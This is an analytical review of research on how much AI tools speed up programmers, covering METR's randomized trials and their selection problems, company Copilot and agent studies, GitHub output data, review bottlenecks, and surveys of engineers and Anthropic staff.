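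The developers reported their own working time before and after review, excluding days spent waiting for a reviewer. They also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check the reports. On tasks with recordings, the reported times implied a 24% slowdown and the recording lengths implied a 25% slowdown, so inaccurate timekeeping probably doesn't explain the result.

On average, the AI tasks took 34% longer. But by chance they were also somewhat harder, since the developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. The researchers corrected for this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for another:

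log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI on a task and 0 if not, and β compares tasks with and without AI that looked equally hard beforehand. The proportional change in time is e^β − 1. Tasks took an estimated 19% longer when AI was allowed (β ≈ 0.174), with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. As a speedup multiplier, that is 0.84x, with an interval from 0.72x to 0.98x.

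This interval treats each task as a separate observation. When the researchers also allowed for chance in which developers took part, one of their methods gave a somewhat wider interval. This one may well reach zero, since the lower limit of the original is only +2%. The trial is therefore only moderately strong evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but much stronger evidence against the large speedup that nearly everyone expected.

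### The gap between perceived and measured speed

Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. The researchers also asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economics experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
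| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

For work that takes ten hours without AI, the developers thought they had needed eight hours with it, but the measured effect implies about twelve. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. This is a reason to distrust surveys, including METR's own, that ask people how much AI speeds them up. But the factor comes from sixteen people using one generation of tools, so dividing every survey answer by 1.5 would be a mistake.

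The developers misjudged the overall effect of AI but were better at judging which tasks suited it. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest savings, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they forecast smaller savings. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the research does not fully explain this gap. One possibility is that people mistake ease for speed. Some participants said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial. Developers may also value things that a trial of working time doesn't measure. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents made people's first solutions more accurate but left them with a poorer understanding of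 their own code, and that users preferred the agents anyway. Poor understanding could slow work months later, when somebody has to change the code.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

The researchers labelled developers' activity in 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. Instead they wrote prompts, checked and cleaned up the AI's output (about 9% of their time) and waited for the AI (about 4%). They were also idle somewhat more often.

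Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

- Developers expected too much of AI and so used it on tasks where it didn't help.
- They already knew their projects very well, which left AI less to contribute.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.
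- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as which odd-looking line keeps older software working.

Excessive optimism is probably a necessary part of the explanation. Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who knew when it would slow them down could have worked without it. The evidence for individual causes is weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself, because the researchers had to divide 246 tasks into small groups to test them. They found unclear evidence for ten of the other causes and evidence against six. One unclear cause was that developers may have done more work on tasks where AI was allowed. They wrote 47% more lines of code on these tasks relative to the forecast time, but this difference could be due to chance, and more lines don't necessarily mean more useful work.

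One participant maintains jsdom, a program of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. He expected writing a large set of tests with AI to take an hour, but it took four hours and twenty minutes. The AI agent ignored conventions visible in neighbouring files, so he had to keep checking its work and rewriting his instructions. After a while it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong again. He found repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game, but he didn't think it was faster. He also warned against reading much into single tasks, since he misjudged how long some would take both with and without AI. For example, one bug fix without AI took six minutes instead of the twenty he had expected.

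### Objections to the 2025 trial

Critics often point out that the developers had little practice with the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before the trial. Becker and colleagues reply that the slowdown was similar for developers with and without Cursor experience, and that it remained when they excluded each developer's first eight AI tasks. The jsdom maintainer, who had hardly used agents before the trial, also doubted that inexperience was a major cause.

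The data can't show whether much longer practice with Cursor would bring a benefit, because only two developers are known to have had more than 50 hours with it. Only one had reported this before publication, and AI appeared to make that person about 25% faster. The other told the researchers afterward that he had more than 100 hours of experience. AI had slowed him down, and counting both developers reduces the apparent gain to roughly zero.

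The researchers also checked several ways the trial itself could have produced the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, and those who finished every assigned task were 21% slower. Three of 54 recordings of tasks assigned to be done without AI showed someone using it anyway, which is too few to matter much. Some reviews were unfinished when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the missing time. Even when they added an hour to every such task in one condition and nothing in the other, the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

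How far the result applies to other work is less clear. AI might well speed up work on a new project with no established conventions or in code the programmer has never seen. Earlier trials that found speedups mostly used small artificial tasks, such as writing a simple web server. Company trials with positive results typically counted output instead of timing fixed tasks. The METR trial also left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code, so its 0.84x measures coding uplift for a particular group of experts, not their total output.

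An outside reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimates what repeated trials might find. If the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of repeats would find that developers using AI took between 55% less time and 193% more. The probability of an average slowdown would be 66% to 79%. The width of the 95% range depends on the amount of variation borrowed from other fields, because a single trial can't show how much its result would change elsewhere. But even a much narrower range would allow for speedups in other settings, as METR's researchers also say.

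Most participants also worked with one AI agent on one task at a time. By late 2025, many programmers were giving several agents separate tasks and reviewing the results as they arrived. The jsdom maintainer thought this approach was more promising, because an agent getting stuck matters less when the programmer is busy with another.

### The follow-up trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomized each task after the developer had described it, but it now paid developers $50 an hour.

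| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Follow-up, new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Readers have misunderstood these figures in opposite ways, partly because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged, apparently because it overlooks the change of sign. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticises posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% boost in productivity. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither group's result on its own shows that AI helped.

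The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger. If the two trials were independent, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between +19% and −18% only about 2% of the time. But better AI isn't the only possible reason, because the tasks, pay and selection of developers also changed.

Surprisingly, the new developers' estimated saving was smaller, even though some of them worked on smaller and less mature projects, where the first trial's list of causes suggests AI should help more. The difference between the two groups is well within the range of chance, so it is only weak evidence against the list. But the follow-up also doesn't support the idea that mature code was the main reason for the first slowdown.

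### Why METR doubts its own follow-up

In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they considered the new data unreliable. Their main concern was a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

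A hypothetical example shows how withholding tasks can bias a trial. A developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on six of them and cuts the time for each of the other four to half an hour.

| Tasks submitted | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Change in time | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten | 2 hours | 1.4 hours | −30% | 1.43x |
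| Two of the AI-friendly tasks withheld | 2 hours | 1.63 hours | −19% | 1.23x |
| All four AI-friendly tasks withheld | 2 hours | 2 hours | 0% | 1x |

The coin flip works perfectly in all three cases, and each result is correct for the tasks the developer submitted, but not for the developer's work as a whole. Collecting more tasks in the same way wouldn't fix this. The first trial found that developers could tell fairly well which tasks suited AI, so the tasks they withheld were probably the ones where it helped most.

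Some withheld tasks should be left out of the average, though. A twenty-hour job that a developer takes on only because AI reduces it to two hours is a Cadillac task, and a trial that included many of these would overstate the gain.

METR thinks the growing reluctance came mainly from developers' higher expectations of AI, and that the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to it. A developer may agree to work without a tool they value for $150 an hour but not for $50. The bias is limited, because the selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI, whose speedup is especially relevant to anyone studying AI companies.

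Some participants also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of these tasks. If people abandon the most tedious tasks, the tasks they finish without AI are unusually quick, which makes AI look less helpful than it is.

Parallel agents made working time hard to define. Suppose a developer gives three agents one task each and finishes all three tasks in three hours, an average of one hour of the developer's time per task. If the developer records three hours for each task because all three were open throughout, the trial counts nine hours of work. A developer could also undercount by recording only the time spent typing instructions and forgetting the time spent checking results.

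METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup, and that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. Withheld tasks and missing developers make the estimates too low. Errors in recorded time could make them too low or too high, and so could differences in quality, since some developers said that their finished work differed between the two conditions. It is therefore reasonable to treat the estimates as a probable lower bound, but the data aren't enough to determine how far above 1.04x or 1.22x the true figure is.

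### Differences between tasks and developers

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for tasks and people with larger gains. Across both groups of developers, AI reduced the time tasks took by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

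TFD then tried to estimate how much speedup selection might have hidden. It assumed that half of the developers and tasks were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which gives a time saving of about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and does not present the result as a best guess.

The true figure could still be above 20%, because the tasks that developers withheld may have suited AI far better than any they submitted, like the job that takes twenty hours without AI and two with it. The 12% figure is also less certain than it looks, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying other options and gave no confidence intervals. The analysis does suggest that the submitted tasks contain no hidden group with a very large speedup. If these developers were really working at 2x, most of the gain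 would have had to come from work that never entered the trial.

### Newer designs

METR also plans to study records of ordinary programming and to keep testing what AI agents can do alone. Using records avoids the problem of refusals, since nobody has to give up AI, but it provides no comparison with work done without AI. For example, METR notes that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes on GitHub, which shows how widely people use the tool but not how much time it saves them.

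*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a standard set of tasks for every new model. Experts would estimate how long each task takes a person without AI, and engineers would then do the tasks with the newest AI. With 50 tasks of about an hour each, this would cost around $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much for specialists such as AI researchers. The proposal makes repeated measurement affordable, but it uses estimates in place of a control group working without AI. If the estimates are 30% too high, every multiplier will be too.

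*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a two-day trial in which robotics developers finished 4 of 21 fixed tasks with an AI agent and 14 of 21 without it. On the second day, the most experienced robotics engineer finished nothing with the agent, and the only success came from the developer who knew AI tools best. The comparison is tiny, but it suggests that specialised work was still difficult for AI in 2026 despite better models, and that practice with AI tools may matter more than the first METR trial could detect.

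METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further, run faster. METR randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 8 / 4.4, or 1.8x.

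This design prevents participants from withholding tasks, and counting only active human time avoids some of the confusion over parallel agents. The task is also closer to research than fixing bugs is. But the pilot used only one task, and its clear numerical goal allows an AI to try many changes and keep those that work. Most research gives less immediate feedback. The 1.8x is also the uplift compared with using Opus 4.6, not compared with working without AI.

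## Field experiments and rollouts of coding assistants at companies

Companies can study far more programmers than METR recruited, since they already employ them and keep records of their work. Most company studies have found that AI helps, including some that used weaker models than METR's first trial did. But many count output instead of timing tasks, and the largest gains come from rollouts in which programmers chose how much to use AI.

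### Timed tasks for freelancers and Google engineers

The best-known early figure comes from a study of freelancers rather than company staff. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork in May and June 2022. They gave GitHub Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Copilot then ran on OpenAI's Codex model and suggested code as the programmer typed. Everyone had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that passed twelve tests, and they were paid between $20 and $160, with more for finishing faster.

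Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is 55.8% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%), or a speedup of 2.26x (about 1.3x to 9x). The interval is wide because only 35 people in each group finished. Participants guessed on average that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, so they underestimated its effect, whereas METR's developers overestimated the effect of AI.

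A toy web server is short and self-contained, and Codex had probably seen many similar programs in training. For *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues wanted a task closer to everyday company work. In summer 2024, they asked 96 Google engineers to add a message-logging service to unfamiliar code, starting from ten files and 474 lines. They randomly chose which engineers could use three AI features in Google's own editor: completing code, adapting pasted code and turning written instructions into edits.

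Engineers with AI took about 21% less time, a speed factor of 1.27x, after adjustment for differences such as seniority. The researchers describe their confidence interval as large and warn that the result may not apply to other tools or later years.

### Randomized access at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured developers' ordinary work instead of a set task. Three companies randomly chose which developers would get Copilot first, and the researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

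| Company | Period | Developers | Random difference in access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | About half got access |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | 61% got access |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | Some teams got access up to six weeks before others |

Many developers with access didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminders months later to raise the share to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would undo the randomization, so the researchers compared everyone who got access with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference:

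effect of using Copilot = difference in output / difference in share of users

If the group with access to Copilot completes 10% more pull requests than the group without it, and its share of users is 40 percentage points higher, then using Copilot raises output by 25% (10% divided by 0.4), assuming that access affects output only through use.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled three experiments with 4,867 developers and found that using Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%). Commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by 14%, but the interval includes zero. Less experienced developers gained more. The journal version adds that results vary across the experiments, so the pooled figure may not describe any one company well.

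| Study | AI tool | Outcome | Change | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | Time on one task | −56% | 2.26x |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–23 | Pull requests per week | +26% | 1.26x |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | Time on one task | −21% | 1.27x |

*Vibe Coding* describes the 26% rise in output as roughly half of the original Copilot figure, but the Copilot figure is a saving in time. As speed factors, the two results are 1.26x and 2.26x, so the 26% gain is about a fifth of the original 126% gain.

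### From autocomplete to agents

These studies tested tools that mostly completed or edited code on request. Since early 2025, programmers have also had agents that edit many files, run tests and correct their own mistakes while the programmer watches. In May 2025, GitHub added an agent that works alone on an assigned task and returns a finished pull request.

Randomized evidence on agents at companies is scarce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls the evidence on agents "limited and mixed" and identifies only one randomized trial, METR's, which recruited open-source developers. Control groups are also harder to maintain than they used to be. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early, in April 2023, because developers without access were asking for it, even though the tool could do much less then. Most of what companies have learned about agents therefore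 comes from rollouts without random assignment.

### The company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and of each developer's use of Cursor and Claude Code.

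Developers who were active in a given month opened an average of 21.2 pull requests that month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, which counts merged pull requests and includes inactive engineers, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Part of that rise might have happened without AI. To estimate AI's share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 (1.8x) while those colleagues go from 20 to 24 (1.2x), the estimated effect is 1.8 / 1.2, or 1.5x. The answer depends on how the comparison handles company-wide changes:

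| Comparison | Change in pull requests |
| --- | --- |
| Company average, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09x |
| Same developer at April 2026 usage, with one adjustment for the period after the order | 1.72x |
| Same developer at April 2026 usage, with an adjustment for every month | 1.46x |
| Average since adoption, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI | 1.14x to 1.18x |

The researchers' main estimate is 1.46x. The two lowest estimates average over early months, when the gain was still small, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. Both also assume that the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 was unrelated to AI. That assumption is probably too strict, since about a third of the developers with no recorded AI use had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. But pressure to meet the target could also have contributed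 to the rise, so the data don't rule out an effect well below 1.46x.

A target based on pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of these checks measures the value of the additional code, and pull requests may have grown partly because AI writes wordier code.

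The company set no limit on AI spending, and the cost of Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The cost per pull request rose from less than $2 to about $19. The company also had many new projects and strong support from management. He and colleagues therefore consider their estimates an upper bound on what the average company could expect.

### From code to shipped product

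Pull requests are still an intermediate product. To see how much of the gain reaches users, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects. Their data cover only public projects and so leave out most work inside companies.

The researchers compared each developer's activity before adopting a tool with their activity 21 to 30 weeks afterwards. Each developer's control was a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when hidden AI use was less common. The table shows the gain at each stage from lines of code to releases, which are packaged versions for users. "All tools" also includes agents that work alone.

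| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents supervised by the developer | All tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 3.28x | 8.41x | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 1.51x | 2.87x | 3.9x |
| Commits | 1.36x | 2.09x | 2.8x |
| Pull requests opened | 1.11x | 1.65x | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.14x | 1.26x | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.10x | 1.20x | 1.3x |

The widely quoted 180% rise in coding activity is the 2.8x figure for commits. It adds separate estimates, one for autocomplete from people who adopted Copilot in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The later group's baseline probably already included some autocomplete, in which case the gains should be multiplied rather than added. Multiplying them would give about 3.3x for commits but still 1.3x for releases.

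The figures also average each developer's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who write little code. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. Among the most active quarter of developers, the three gains in commits add up to about 90%, half the headline figure. Professional programmers are probably more like this group than like occasional contributors.

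Developers may adopt a tool during a busy period, which would inflate its estimated effect. Those who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits months later. Demirer and colleagues treat this increase as an upper bound on the bias, which leaves most of the gain from agents.

The gain shrinks most between lines of code and files, before any colleague has reviewed the code. AI often writes longer code for the same function, so much of the 17.3x gain in lines may not have been extra work. Longer code can't explain the later drops as easily. With supervised agents, pull requests rise by 65% but releases by only 20%, and between those two stages people have to review changes, combine them and decide that a product is ready.

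To estimate how tightly human work limits output, Demirer and colleagues fitted a constant-elasticity formula to the autocomplete figures. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort that stays the same:

gain at next stage = (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

A is the gain at the previous stage, and the exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If developers write 3.28x as many lines of code, the formula gives 1.55x for files, 1.30x for commits and, after three more stages, 1.09x for releases. Even with unlimited code, releases would rise by only about 9.5%. In this model, autocomplete had already provided nearly all the benefit possible from writing code faster alone.

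Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which exceeds that ceiling and suggests that they also help with later stages. The ceiling should therefore rise as AI takes over more of the testing and review. The formula is a rough guide because it uses the same elasticity for every stage and relies on human bottlenecks that were inferred from the pattern of losses, not observed.

The number of releases may also understate progress, because a team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each version contains twice as many improvements. The estimate for releases also uses only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, about an eighth of those in the estimate for commits.

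App store data can be used to check whether demand has grown along with the supply of software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions also increased. But each month's new apps didn't get more downloads or ratings in total during their first three months, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

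### Review as a bottleneck

He and colleagues studied a company where code arrived faster than people could check it. Pull requests grew 3.1x from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5x, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours to finish in 2026, up from 63 before the surge.

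So far, the company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and AI-written pull requests didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These figures wouldn't capture problems that take longer to appear.

Organizations that work on AI show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 such organizations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on both kinds of pull request. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests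 written by a person with AI had received no outside review or comment.

If a company insists on careful code review, changes wait in a queue and the speedup shrinks. If it relaxes review, merged pull requests keep rising, but part of the increase comes from checking each change less. A multiplier based on merged pull requests includes that part in the speedup.

### Why the results differ from METR's slowdown

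Peng and colleagues found a large speedup in 2022, while METR found a 19% increase in working time in 2025. A likely reason for the difference is that METR's developers were changing large projects they knew very well, while Peng's participants were writing a small program from scratch. Model quality can't explain the difference, because METR's participants had much stronger models.

Other company results fit this explanation. The Google engineers worked on unfamiliar code. At the company with the 2x target, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not fully explain the difference.

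The evidence on experience is less consistent. Junior developers gained more from Copilot in Cui and colleagues' experiments, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers. But He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Knowing a particular project well may matter more than years of experience.

Practice may also matter, since most of METR's developers had used Cursor for only a short time. He and colleagues estimate a gain of about 12% when a developer starts using AI, and a doubling after nine months. They associate most of the growth with accumulated use, but the models also improved over those months, and the data can't separate the two effects. Among early adopters of Claude Code on GitHub, the gain fell at first and rose sharply only after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Gradual learning would not easily produce that pattern,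 so Demirer and colleagues attribute the later growth mainly to better models.

The studies also measure different things. METR randomized tasks and timed them, while Cui and colleagues randomized people or teams and counted output. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on coding and completes ten pull requests, at two hours each. AI cuts the time for each one to 1.6 hours. A trial that randomizes tasks finds a speed factor of 2 / 1.6, or 1.25x, however the engineer spends the saved time. A trial that randomizes people gives a different answer for each way of using it:

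| What the engineer does with AI | Coding hours | Pull requests | Measured factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spends the saved time on other work | 16 | 10 | 1x |
| Keeps the same coding hours | 20 | 12.5 | 1.25x |
| Moves four hours from other work to coding | 24 | 15 | 1.5x |

Randomizing people captures engineers' choices, including which tasks they do, and gives them months to learn the tool. But counting pull requests ignores the value of whatever the engineers stopped doing. AI could also make each task take longer and still raise output if engineers run several agents at once.

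Randomizing tasks requires far fewer participants than randomizing people, because each developer serves as their own comparison. Pull requests per week vary widely between people and from week to week, so Cui and colleagues, who randomized people, needed 4,867 developers to get an interval about as wide, in proportional terms, as METR got by randomizing the tasks of 16. The main weakness of METR's approach is that developers can withhold tasks from the study. When people are randomized, the main risk is that the groups affect each other. A developer without AI may have to review a lot of extra code from colleagues who have it, which slows the control group and exaggerates the gain. Microsoft reduced this problem by assigning 1,130 of its developers by team.

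### Product engineering and research

These studies measured software development, not research. The participants built web servers, logging services and customer-support software, and the researchers counted pull requests or timed the work. A research team can merge twice as many pull requests and learn nothing new if it runs the wrong experiments.

Even if the 2.09x were a pure coding uplift, the square-root rule for a researcher who spends half the time coding would give a researcher uplift of 1.45x, and Greenblatt's rule for scarce computing power would reduce that to a software multiplier of about 1.2x. The same steps turn the main estimate of 1.46x into a multiplier of about 1.1x. Both multipliers are rough, partly because a count of pull requests already reflects any hours that developers moved into coding.

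Research code could also benefit more than product code does. Researchers often write short new programs for a single experiment, which resemble the newer projects where AI helped most, and they can run them without a formal review or release. But research has its own bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues found that some of the gain in code output was lost before release, which is a reason to expect similar losses between code and discoveries, and to be careful with figures such as the eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic. Their results don't show how large the losses in research would be.

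## Surveys of engineers, researchers and forecasters

The company studies mostly followed product engineers, and research has no good equivalent of counting pull requests. The easiest way to find out how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. Surveys are cheap and can cover work that no trial has studied, but they record what people believe about their own productivity, and in METR's first trial such beliefs were far too optimistic.

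### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people. The largest group was 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers, and 48 people who had founded or managed an organisation. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months.

One question asked about speed, and three asked about value in different terms:

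- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates because of Cadillac tasks, such as an academic using AI to build a small website, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Some respondents may have answered the value questions with speed in mind.

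METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. By these estimates, the gain above 1x more than tripled in the first year, doubling about every seven months, but would grow by only half in the second. The 2027 forecast is below even the 2.7x that a straight line through the first two figures would give. Respondents may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may be cautious about large numbers. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would test their forecast.

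### Checks on the answers

METR removed 10 of the 359 respondents because their answers contained too many warning signs, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with AI programming tools in general. Only about a third of respondents had no warning signs. The most common one was an impossible division of working time. Removing more or fewer people made little difference to most of the results.

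Answers to the three value questions were moderately correlated but less consistent than METR had intended. Someone who would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half the value without it, yet the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected higher numbers from the question about copies, because people working in parallel get in each other's way, but it found no clear sign of this. Respondents probably have a general impression that AI helps a lot, and the wording affects whether they report 1.4x or 2x.

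As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was worth 29% of salary. If pay equaled the value of a person's work, this would imply an uplift of 1 / (1 − 0.29), or 1.4x, which is at the bottom of the surveyed range. But employers receive most of the benefit from better tools, the salaries were Claude's estimates, and some people offered more than their whole estimated salary. METR considers this evidence weak.

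None of these checks can show that the answers are accurate. Respondents' retrospective estimate of 1.3x for March 2025 is close to the 1.32x that developers in METR's first trial forecast at about that time, but the trial measured 0.84x. The two groups did different work, but the similarity suggests that respondents remembered what people believed in early 2025 rather than how much AI actually changed their speed.

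About 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR suspects that those who did had thought more about the topic or had unusual views on AI. It paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which may have attracted some people with less interest in the subject. The direction of the bias is unclear. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains, so if heavy users were also more likely to respond, the medians are too high for technical workers in general.

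METR's own staff, who responded at a much higher rate, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they could have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

METR also reviewed the seven respondents who gave at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of AI agents. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this showed greater output rather than greater value. The last two gave too little information to judge. These findings are a good reason to distrust averages that a few very large answers can pull upward, but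 they are weaker evidence against the medians, which would hardly change if all seven people had answered 2x.

Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but most of the surveys are newer, so part of the difference could come from better AI. METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that collected both survey and experimental evidence from the same people on the same measure.

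### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has asked its technical staff similar questions and published the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. These surveys are more directly relevant to how fast AI research is moving, because the respondents do that research.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, seven staff members each spent over two hours testing the model on their own work. Six gave a number for their productivity gain: 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%. The median is 25%, or 1.25x. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting an average of about 4x for Claude Mythos Preview.

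| Model | Respondents | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7, of whom 6 gave numbers | 1.25x | 1.38x | 1.35x |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 2x | 3.2x | – |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, including staff in maintenance and infrastructure | 2x | 2.52x | – |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 130 | – | – | About 4x |

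The switch from an ordinary mean to a geometric mean explains little of the rise to 4x. A geometric mean is never higher than an ordinary mean, so the figure for Opus 4.6 would have been at most 2.52x on the April measure, and the rise would have been at least as large.

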